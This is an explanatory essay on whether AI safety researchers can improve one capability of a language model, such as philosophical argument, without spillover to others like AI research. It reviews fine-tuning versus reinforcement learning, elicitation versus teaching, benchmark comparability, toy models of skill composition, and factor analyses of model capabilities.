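# Whether narrow AI capabilities can be advanced one at a time by elicitation or fine-tuning

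## What selective improvement means and how to measure it

Selective improvement means making an AI model better at one chosen class of tasks while its other abilities stay roughly the same. The models are mostly large language models, which learn from text to continue text and can now write software, solve mathematical problems and argue about ethics. Some AI safety researchers would like models that are much better at philosophical argument or forecasting, without also speeding up the research that makes AI more powerful. Critics doubt that this is possible. If it is, someone might also be able to use the same method to make models better at AI research.

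A capability is what a model can do on a class of tasks, as distinct from what it tends to do. The doubt that capabilities can be improved one at a time rests on two separate claims. The first, spillover, is that training or prompting a model for one capability also changes its others. The second, method reuse, is that a technique that raised one capability will raise a different one if someone applies it there, perhaps in another model.

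Spillover and reuse of the training method can each occur without the other. Suppose a team pays philosophers to write ten thousand worked arguments, trains a model on them, and finds that the model has improved only at philosophy. There is no spillover, but the same method of paying experts, collecting examples and training on them would work just as well for machine-learning research, with different experts. Now suppose a team trains a model on formal mathematics, using a program that checks every proof. The model may also improve at coding and puzzles, which would be large spillover, but the method can't be used for philosophy because no program can check a philosophical argument. The practical risks also differ. Spillover comes with the model whether or not anyone wanted it, while reuse requires a second party who learns the method and has a reason to apply it elsewhere, so it depends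 much more on what the first team publishes.

### How a model acquires a skill

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training then shapes it towards the behaviour the developers want. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, and the base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Prompting, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters (its internal numbers) unchanged. It changes only the input, for instance by adding a few solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning.

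Research on selectivity repeatedly uses two kinds of fine-tuning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare them on the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they had a larger model write full solutions, discarded those with a wrong final answer, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. For reinforcement learning (RL), the smaller model produced its own attempts without being given any solutions, and the training made attempts with a correct final answer more likely.

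SFT therefore needs good examples, and RL of this kind needs answers that someone can check. Mathematics and much of programming have both. Conceptual reasoning, meaning argument about questions with little evidence and no practically checkable answer, has only examples of uneven quality. To use RL on philosophy, a team would have to have a human or another model judge the answers instead, and it is far from obvious that RL would still work as well.

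### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

A score can rise after fine-tuning because the model learned an ability it lacked, or because training elicited one it already had but ordinary prompts failed to bring out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score on a plain prompt before training. Accuracy during training does not cleanly separate the two cases either, because it can rise in both.

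Another way to measure improvement is by excess description length (EDL), the amount of predictive information that training moves from the data into the model. Before the model trains on each example, researchers record how improbable it rates the correct answer, in bits (a probability of one half scores one bit, and one quarter scores two). From each score they subtract the finished model's average score on new questions of the same kind, then add up the differences to get the EDL. In an invented example, if the first four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 bits and the finished model averages 0.5, the EDL over those four is 2.1 bits. Training on random labels, however long, yields an EDL of about zero because nothing in them carries over to new questions.

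A model may need very little information to show a latent ability. It might reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to settle which kind of response the task calls for. Teaching a new ability works differently in the toy models of Donoway and colleagues. When a task draws on many separate concepts, each further example contributes more than the last until the examples cover nearly all the concepts, and then the returns fall.

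Experiments on real models support this. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL across several model families, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases needs only a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures how many parameters must be trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

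Researchers have not settled how much of post-training is elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that RL adds no new knowledge or reasoning ability and only makes the model more likely to produce correct outputs it could already produce. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) likewise holds that post-training adds little to what the model learned in pretraining. Both papers base this claim on earlier work and do not test it, while *Bits That Count* finds that teaching does occur and can be distinguished from elicitation.

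Whether a skill is already latent in a model or has to be learned from scratch matters for both claims. If skill at philosophy is latent, a handful of examples might elicit it, but another handful might then elicit a latent skill at AI research, at a price almost anyone could pay. If the model has to learn philosophy from scratch, most of the cost goes into philosophical data, which would be of little use to a team with other aims.

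It also affects the baseline. A base model's score on a plain prompt may understate what it can do, since people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025, *The Elicitation Game*). If mathematics training teaches a model to put its answer where the marking program looks for it, the model's code score may rise with no change in its ability to code. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, because models learn the format early and quickly.

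### Two ratios

Two numbers make the claims measurable. For spillover:

s = gain on an untargeted capability ÷ gain on the target

For method reuse:

r = gain on a second capability when the method targets it ÷ gain on the first capability when the method targeted that

In an invented example, training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60 and its code score from 30 to 34, but lowers its logic puzzle score from 20 to 18. For code, s is 4/20, or 0.2. For puzzles it is −2/20, or −0.1, a case of forgetting. The team then returns to the base model and applies the same method to code, which raises the code score by 15 points, so r is 15/20, or 0.75. The comparison is fair only if both runs start from the same base model and take about the same effort. If the code run took ten times the computing power, an r of 0.75 would be a much weaker sign of reuse.

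Selectivity is high when s is close to zero. But s is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. An s of 0.2 is harmless when the target gained two points but may not be when it gained fifty.

Ratios are also unreliable when the denominator is small. The Transferability Index of Huan and colleagues, a published measure similar to s, divides the average percentage gain on a group of other benchmarks (standard tests for models) by the average percentage gain on mathematics benchmarks, then multiplies by 100. One of their SFT models has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning tasks, which means its average percentage gain on those tasks was about seven times its gain on mathematics, even though its code score fell from 29.7 to 23.5. Nearly all of that figure comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, while the mathematics gain was about 18%.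 Without ACPBench, the index is roughly −25. With ACPBench included but gains measured in raw points instead of percentages, the ratio is about 3 instead of 7.4. All three models that the team trained, whether by SFT or RL, finished between 65 and 70 on ACPBench, so the base model may have been failing more on the form of the answer than on the planning.

### Why points on different tests do not compare

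A deeper problem is that s divides points on one test by points on another, and a point may not represent the same amount of improvement on both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and GPT-5 at its medium setting in August 2025. Between the two models, the score rose from 7% to 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The gain was therefore 80 points on one mathematics test and 24 on the other. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had to put several mathematics benchmarks on a common scale before combining them.

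Score changes are also less informative near the ends of a test's range. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so its score had almost no room to rise on the first or fall on the second. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a rough estimate of this effect using a toy model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fixes a model's general capability to within about 0.75 points on Epoch AI's index, while a score of 95% leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points. A finding of "no spillover" is therefore very weak evidence if the base model had already nearly mastered the test.

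The simplest fix is to standardise each gain by dividing it by the standard deviation of scores across a reference group of models. If that standard deviation is 20 points for mathematics and 8 for code, the mathematics gain in the invented example is one standard deviation and the code gain is half of one. The value of s for code then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The result depends heavily on the choice of group, since very similar models have little spread in their scores, which makes every gain look large.

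A more careful repair fits a curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that scores follow an S-shape:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve, which is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Inverting the curve converts a score into a capability. In the invented example, s for code becomes 0.23 if both tests have the same α, and 0.45 if the code test has half the α of the mathematics test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) fits curves to single questions within a domain and allows for guessing, with a floor of one quarter for a question with four options.

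Ho and colleagues summarize a model's capability as a single number, though they concede that no single number captures everything a model can do. Selective improvement departs from that assumption, and their method shows such departures as gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures capability in each domain separately. It keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and re-estimates each model's capability from the tests of one domain alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on mathematics like a model whose general index is 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used this measure and found Anthropic's Claude models uneven in the way the title describes. Because these scores come from finished models, they don't show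 which step in training caused the unevenness.

Gains in index points can be converted into months of general progress. The best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a fine-tuning run that added 5 points in mathematics and 1 in code would have brought a little over four months of general progress in mathematics and under one month in code. On this scale, an s of 1 means that the two skills moved together as they do when models improve across the board. The conversion depends on which models set the pace. Models without extended reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year, and at that pace 5 points equal ten months of progress. Epoch AI also scales every domain to the general pace, so the domain indices cannot be used to tell whether mathematics has improved faster than code over the years.

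The error bars are also wide. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5, a gap equal to about four months of progress. Testing a model on the same questions before and after training removes part of that noise, but it could still miss a small spillover.

### What would count as evidence

A training run is evidence of spillover if it improves the target skill and also improves other skills by more than chance and format can explain. Checking this requires a control, such as the base model with a good prompt, or a copy of it trained for equally long on unrelated material. An s near zero is evidence against spillover if scores on the other tests had room to change and the target gain was large enough to matter. If the target gained only two points, an s of zero doesn't show what would happen with a thirty-point gain.

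Broad averages can hide large changes in particular skills. If training adds 20 points on one question in twenty, the overall score rises by only one point. Similarly, s can average near zero over a dozen benchmarks and still be substantial for AI research, the skill that the critics worry about most. Forgetting makes averages even harder to interpret, since a loss from one cause can cancel a gain from another, and a better prompt might restore the lost ability.

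One clear counterexample would refute the claim that a skill can never be improved alone. The claim that attempts usually affect other skills too is harder to refute, and it matters more to anyone deciding whether to try.

An experiment can test method reuse by applying one procedure to two capabilities and changing only the examples, questions and grader. An r well above zero shows that reuse is possible for that pair. An r near zero is evidence against it if the second capability had room to improve and the team made a competent attempt, though a single failure may only reflect a poor grader or too little data.

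The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the method. A method described as "train on good examples" will almost by definition work on something else too, while "use these five hundred philosophy questions" is too specific to do so. For safety, the relevant description is between these, at the level of detail another team could take from a published account and apply to its own problem.

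## What theory and small models say about separable skills

In the simplest mathematical account of learning, training on one skill leaves every other skill exactly where it was. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, treat each skill as a separate function and a model as a weighted sum of these functions, so training only has to find the weights. No input ever calls on two skills at once. The training error then splits into one term per skill, and each skill grows along its own S-shaped curve:

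q(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/q(0) − 1) e^(−afT))

Here q(T) is the skill's strength after training for time T, as a fraction of full mastery; f is the share of training examples that concern that skill; and a is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The strengths of the other skills don't appear in the formula. If f is zero, the exponent is also zero and the skill stays at q(0), so s is zero for every skill outside the training data.

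Nam and colleagues built this independence into their model, but the model also describes small neural networks fairly well when the skills are unrelated. They fitted one constant to a two-layer network learning a single skill, and the formula then predicted when a similar network would learn each of five skills.

Skills in a language model may be hard to separate. One skill may be built out of others, two may use the same neurons, and many may rely on the same general strategies.

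### Skills built from other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied dependence between skills with a task about parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each input has control bits, which select the problem, and task bits, which hold the data. In a tiny version with two control bits and four task bits, problem A concerns the first two task bits and problem B the last two. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1, the answers are:

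| Control bits | Problem | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1 0 | odd |
| 0 1 | B | 1 1 | even |
| 1 1 | A and B combined | 1 0 1 1 | odd |

A network that can solve A and B needs only one more step to solve the combined problem, because the two parities determine the combined parity. For example, an odd number plus an even number is always odd. Without A and B, the network has to find all the relevant bits at once. Finding only some of them doesn't improve its predictions, because even all but one of the relevant bits give no clue to the parity.

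The real experiment used 64 task bits and four component tasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on an equal mix of the four components and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. The team also trained 40 networks on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples in the same amount of training.

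One explanation is that a network's first layer computes the component parities and its second layer combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned it from the mixed data, so the components must help in some other way too.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and doubt that effects this strong are common. For example, developers can train a self-driving car without a broad collection of text. Parity is also an extreme case because it gives no partial credit, whereas someone who has learned half of what makes a good philosophical argument will usually argue somewhat better.

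The networks in the experiment were also trained from scratch, while fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned from very broad data. If pretraining has supplied the components of philosophical argument, fine-tuning may need to add only the composite. If a component is missing, such as the ability to keep track of a long chain of conditionals, training has to supply it, and the model could probably use it in mathematics and code as well. The closest small-scale analogue would be to train a network that has only the components on the composite alone. Michaud and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their result supports the need for a broad base much more than the claim that later improvements must also be broad.

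### Skills that share neurons

A network may store two skills in the same place even when neither depends on the other. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity problems, each with three component tasks and a composite task. They tried to keep one family's composite task and remove the other's by pruning, or deleting, neurons. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the composite task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that changed it least.

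Some neurons mattered for problems in both families. Even after the team had pruned as much as it could while preserving the wanted task, a little retraining often restored part of the unwanted one. The overlap varied widely with the random starting weights. Heavy pruning permanently removed the unwanted task from some networks, but much of it came back in others. Since the tasks were the same each time, they alone do not determine whether a network handles them separately.

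Further training can force the skills apart. Michaud and colleagues continued to train on the wanted composite while adding a group-sparsity penalty, which charges for the size of each neuron's weights taken together:

penalty = λ × the sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the charge applies to whole neurons, training shrinks many of them to almost nothing and concentrates the wanted skill in the rest. After 10,000 steps of this, the team could delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. But this separates the skills by destroying one of them. It is closer to unlearning, the deliberate removal of an ability from a model, than to improving one skill while the other stays the same.

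The evidence from language models is more limited. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. They compared deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python with deleting parts at random. Targeted deletion did less damage at first, but after moderate retraining the two versions performed about equally well. In one comparison, the targeted version returned to the original model's error of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps of retraining, and the random version had reached 1.301 by then. The team concludes that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their method could identify.

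That qualification matters because the method was poor at identifying some of the parts. It used a shortcut to estimate each part's importance instead of deleting the part and measuring the effect. The estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.80 for neurons, but at only 0.05 for the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Targeted pruning of the residual stream was therefore close to random pruning. The team also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to their other abilities.

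If two skills share neurons, fine-tuning for one will change weights that the other uses. This probably causes some spillover, but the other skill could improve or get worse, and pruning experiments can't show by how much.

### Skills that share a strategy

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes large models so general. If a model is a large collection of special-purpose circuits, extracting the ones for a single subject should be possible in principle. If its abilities come from one unified algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to build. A model could also fall between these, with a limited set of general strategies that it uses across many subjects.

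Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, base a theory of RL on this middle possibility. They first compared Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with a version they had trained by RL on mathematics. Each model answered each of 240 questions 16 times, and another language model grouped the answers by strategy. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, compared with 2.66 for the trained model. On one programming question, the base model used three methods over its 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time.

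About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to tell. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

In the theory, a model answers a question in two stages. It picks a strategy z from a fixed list, then uses that strategy to produce an answer. For a target question x′ that was not in the training data, the theory needs four quantities:

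- π₀(z | x′) is the probability that the base model picks strategy z for the target question.
- M(x′) is the set of valid strategies, those that can solve the target question.
- c(x′, xᵢ) is the overlap between the model's internal representations of the target question and of training question xᵢ. It is zero if the two representations have nothing in common.
- S(x′) is the set of strategies with the most support from training. The support for a strategy is the sum of the overlaps c(x′, xᵢ) over all the training questions for which that strategy is valid.

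RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. It is usually based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Cheng and colleagues prove that if this penalty is positive but vanishingly small, and training continues until nothing changes, the model ends up with

π_RL(z | x′) = π₀(z | x′) / π₀(S(x′) | x′) for every z in S(x′), and zero for every other strategy.

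In other words, RL removes the strategies that lack the most support and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the others. The probability of picking a valid strategy for the target is then

π₀(S(x′) ∩ M(x′) | x′) / π₀(S(x′) | x′)

that is, the base model's weight on strategies that are both supported and valid, divided by its weight on all supported strategies.

Suppose the base model approaches the target question with algebra with probability 0.5, a systematic search with probability 0.3, and a diagram with probability 0.2. Only the search solves the target question. The training data has two questions, each with an overlap of 0.4 with the target. Algebra and search both solve both training questions, so each has support of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Diagrams solve neither, so the diagram has no support. RL removes the diagram and rescales the other two probabilities. The probability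 of choosing the search rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.375, even though the target question was never in the training data.

If the only change is that the search works on just one of the training questions, its support falls to 0.4 while algebra's stays at 0.8. Strategies survive training together only if their support is exactly equal, so only algebra survives and the chance of solving the target falls to zero. The trained model no longer uses the search, even though the base model's preferences are the same and the search still works on one training question.

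These two cases give very different values of s, assuming that the base model has the same preferences on the training questions and carries out every valid strategy correctly. In the first case, success rises from 0.8 to 1 on the training questions and by 0.075 on the target, so s is 0.375. In the second case, average success in training rises by 0.35 and success on the target falls by 0.3, so s is about −0.86.

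The shift builds up gradually during training. If RL multiplies the odds of algebra over search by four on a training question that has an overlap of 0.5 with the target, it multiplies those odds on the target by 4^0.5, or two. With no overlap, the odds on the target don't change.

### Why imitation may cause more forgetting

RL rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, but SFT reinforces only the strategy in the worked solution. In the first case, algebra and search both solve both training questions. If a teacher solves both with algebra, SFT pushes the probability of search on the target towards zero, whereas RL would have raised it to 0.375. If the teacher uses search both times, SFT pushes it towards one. SFT can therefore do better than RL on a given target, but its effect depends much more on which strategies the teacher uses. Cheng and colleagues expect SFT to cause more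 forgetting for this reason, especially when the teacher and the student tend to use different strategies, and their benchmark results are broadly consistent with this.

Their theorem for SFT describes the limit of infinite training, which models approach slowly. If the support for two strategies differs by 0.4, ten times as much training multiplies the odds between them by only about 2.5. A normal run goes through the data once or a few times, so the theory predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

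It also implies that a model can forget a skill when trained on its own answers. If the base model usually uses algebra, most of its correct solutions will too, and SFT on those solutions will gradually push out the search. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran SFT on a model's own correct answers, collected before training began. For a similar gain on the target task, this caused significantly more forgetting than RL. They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current model generates during training. SFT caused much less forgetting when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

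Chen and colleagues also used a toy model in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. If the model itself is a single bell curve, it can learn the new task only by moving away from the old knowledge. For the same gain of 0.9 on the new task, this model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under SFT and 0.70 under RL. When the model had two bell curves, it lost 0.12 under SFT, while RL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Nearly all of the forgetting under RL therefore disappeared once the model had somewhere separate to put the new skill. A large language model presumably has more than one such place, but it is also very different from a model made of two bell curves.

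Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a rival explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model from its base, measured by KL divergence on the new task alone. To test this, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and the same curve fitted both SFT and RL. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

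The digit task has many correct solutions, some much closer to the base network than others. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the base network gives a probability of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. The nearest fully correct solution gives 0.75 to "4" and 0.25 to "8". A network that calls every even digit "0" would be just as correct but much further away. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a network on the nearest solution, it forgot even less than a network trained with RL. This weakens the idea that imitation itself causes forgetting, and suggests that a team could reduce forgetting by choosing training answers close to those the base model already gives.

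The solution nearest the base model removes the wrong options and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest, as in the theorem of Cheng and colleagues, so the two explanations are partly compatible. KL divergence predicts how much a model will forget overall, while the strategy theory is about which abilities it will lose. Staying close to the base model is also easier when the skill is latent, since every solution is far away if the base model gives almost no probability to any correct answer.

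### How well the assumptions hold

The strategy theory assumes that training can change which strategies and answers the model attaches to its internal representation of a question, but not the representation itself. Real fine-tuning usually changes both. It can make the representations of two questions more or less similar, which changes the overlaps the theory depends on.

The proof also assumes that the representations of different training questions are orthogonal, so that a change on one question has no effect on another. This is implausible for thousands of mathematics problems, many of which are nearly identical. Cheng and colleagues note that the proof also works if the representations are only linearly independent, meaning that no question's representation is a weighted sum of the others'. But for the 48,000 problems in their training set to have linearly independent representations,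 each representation would have to be at least 48,000 numbers long, and a model of this size typically uses several thousand numbers for each token (a word or part of a word).

The result also depends heavily on the penalty. Without it, the theory predicts that the model will collapse onto whichever valid strategy it used most at the start. In the first case of the worked example, that strategy is algebra, so success on the target would fall to zero instead of rising to 0.375. The experiments do not show such a sharp difference. Chen and colleagues found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in RL with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit penalty and still saw little forgetting under RL. Real runs may stop too early for the predicted collapse to appear.

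A larger penalty makes the outcome less extreme. In the second case, where the search loses all its probability, a penalty weight of 0.4 would leave it with a probability of 0.17. A weight of 0.05, which Chen and colleagues used, would leave it with about 1 in 5,000. The theorem's exact zeros therefore hold only in the limit, but training with a realistic penalty could still come close to them if it ran for long enough.

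Cheng and colleagues get from choosing a strategy to solving a question by assuming that practice in carrying out strategies on the training questions doesn't transfer to the target. If training on mathematics makes a model more careful with arithmetic, and this helps it with physics, their formula for success will miss the gain. Michaud and colleagues studied this kind of dependence, so the strategy theory probably underestimates positive spillover wherever skills share components.

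The theory is also hard to test as it stands, because Cheng and colleagues do not measure the overlaps or the supported strategies in their language models. Without those measurements, the theory can explain either a gain or a loss after the fact. The individual cases they discuss don't show whether it is right. In one, the task was to use a software tool to fetch five facts about axolotls. The base model made a single correct request. The model trained on mathematics made the same request, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the marking program counted the answer as wrong. This could be called a change of strategy, but the model may just no longer tend to stop after making a request, which a better prompt might fix.

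### Predictions for spillover

If skills are independent, as in the model of Nam and colleagues, s is zero for everything outside the training data, however large the gain on the target. If the target instead depends on component skills, s is positive for any component the base model lacks. This spillover should shrink as base models improve, because fewer components will be missing. It may also go undetected if the model is tested straight after training. In the parity experiments, the components made the composite much easier to learn, but each network still had to learn it. A model that acquires a missing component through philosophy training might therefore show no immediate gain in AI research, and so an s of zero, but learn AI research faster later.

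Shared neurons can raise or lower s. Since the overlap between skills varied so much from one small network to the next, the value of s for one base model may poorly predict the value for another, even if the training data is identical.

Under the strategy theory, s can also have either sign, but a stronger base model doesn't necessarily bring it closer to zero, because a model with many good strategies can lose more of them when training favors a few. Subject matter may also be a poor guide to which questions affect each other, since that depends on how the model represents them. A mathematics problem and a philosophical puzzle could affect each other strongly if the model represents them similarly, while two mathematics problems might hardly interact.

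The account based on KL divergence covers only losses. It predicts that negative spillover will grow as fine-tuning moves the model further from its base. A team could check this during training using only the new task, without listing every ability the model might lose. This check would not reveal gains in AI research, because a run that stays close to the base model and forgets almost nothing could still improve other skills.

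## How capabilities vary together across models

Theory can't settle how far the skills of large models depend on each other, so researchers have also looked at the scores of finished models. If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at code, the two skills may draw on a common ability. Four invented models show the pattern:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
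| A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 65 |

The models come in the same order on every test, and the correlation between any two tests is at least 0.93. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how close such a table is to being one-dimensional. It rescales every test to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to one. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. In the invented table, the first component weights the three tests almost equally and accounts for 97% of the variance, so one number per model reproduces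 nearly the whole table. The remaining 3% includes details such as model C's code score, which is lower than expected from its other two scores.

If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance. A large first component mostly reflects strong correlations between the tests, and it doesn't show why they correlate.

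Factor analysis instead starts from an assumption about where scores come from. With a single factor, the assumption is

score of model i on test j = λⱼFᵢ + eᵢⱼ

F is a factor, meaning a hidden ability of the model, λ is the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on that ability), and e is whatever is specific to the test, including noise. There can be several factors, and they may correlate. A general factor is a single factor that accounts for much of the variation across all the tests. Some factor studies report shares of the common variance, which leaves out e, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from PCA.

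### From three factors to one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 period on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together, the factors explained 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions (instruction tuning) tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50).

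The scores of individual models complicate this. On scales where the average model is at about zero, the smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.51 for language modelling and its instruction-tuned counterpart scored −4.00, while their reasoning scores barely differed. The largest GPT-3 model scored −0.02 for reasoning and its latest tuned counterpart scored 3.58, with no fall in language modelling. The loss in language modelling and the gain in reasoning therefore occurred in different models, although the models in each pair may differ in more than their tuning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their factor model fitted the data rather poorly, but a second method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same three factors.

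Later studies had more models and found one dimension that explained much more of the variation than any other. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied PCA to the scores of 77 pretrained models without post-training on eight benchmarks. The first three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. The second component emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Very few tests support these distinctions, because only one benchmark was devoted to mathematics and one to programming.

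Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, the average correlation between those tests was 0.73, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with model size. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explained at least 58% of the variance on each benchmark.

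The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors in random data of the same shape. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

The choice of tests matters at least as much, because a general factor is general only across the tests included. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because their tasks included several direct measures of text prediction, which the later studies left out. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models visual pattern puzzles from an existing dataset, and scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since they tested at most ten models.

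### What the general factor measures

Models differ enormously in size, and bigger models are better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) mainly objects that earlier factor studies ignore size, so their general factor is often a stand-in for it. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu. Size therefore explained about a quarter of the average correlation. The dominant factor disappears in Kearns's alternative model, where size affects a set of capabilities and these in turn affect the scores, with some measurement error.

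The results of Ruan and colleagues also point to scale. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, they found that

first component ≈ θ log(C) + ν

C is the computing power used in training, and θ and ν are constants for that family. The fit was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, even for StarCoder, a family trained on code. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability.

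Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot and covered 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, and adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are trained on better data with better methods.

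Comparisons between domains have the same problem. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The second figure is weaker evidence that mathematics and code go together than it looks, because some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the newest of these above the oldest. Reading and arithmetic scores would also correlate across a school with pupils aged five to twelve, even if arithmetic lessons did not teach children to read.

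### What remains after general capability

Some differences between models have little to do with how advanced they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to a broader set of benchmarks, with missing scores filled in from similar models. The first component explained only about half of the variance. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software, and negative weights to visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

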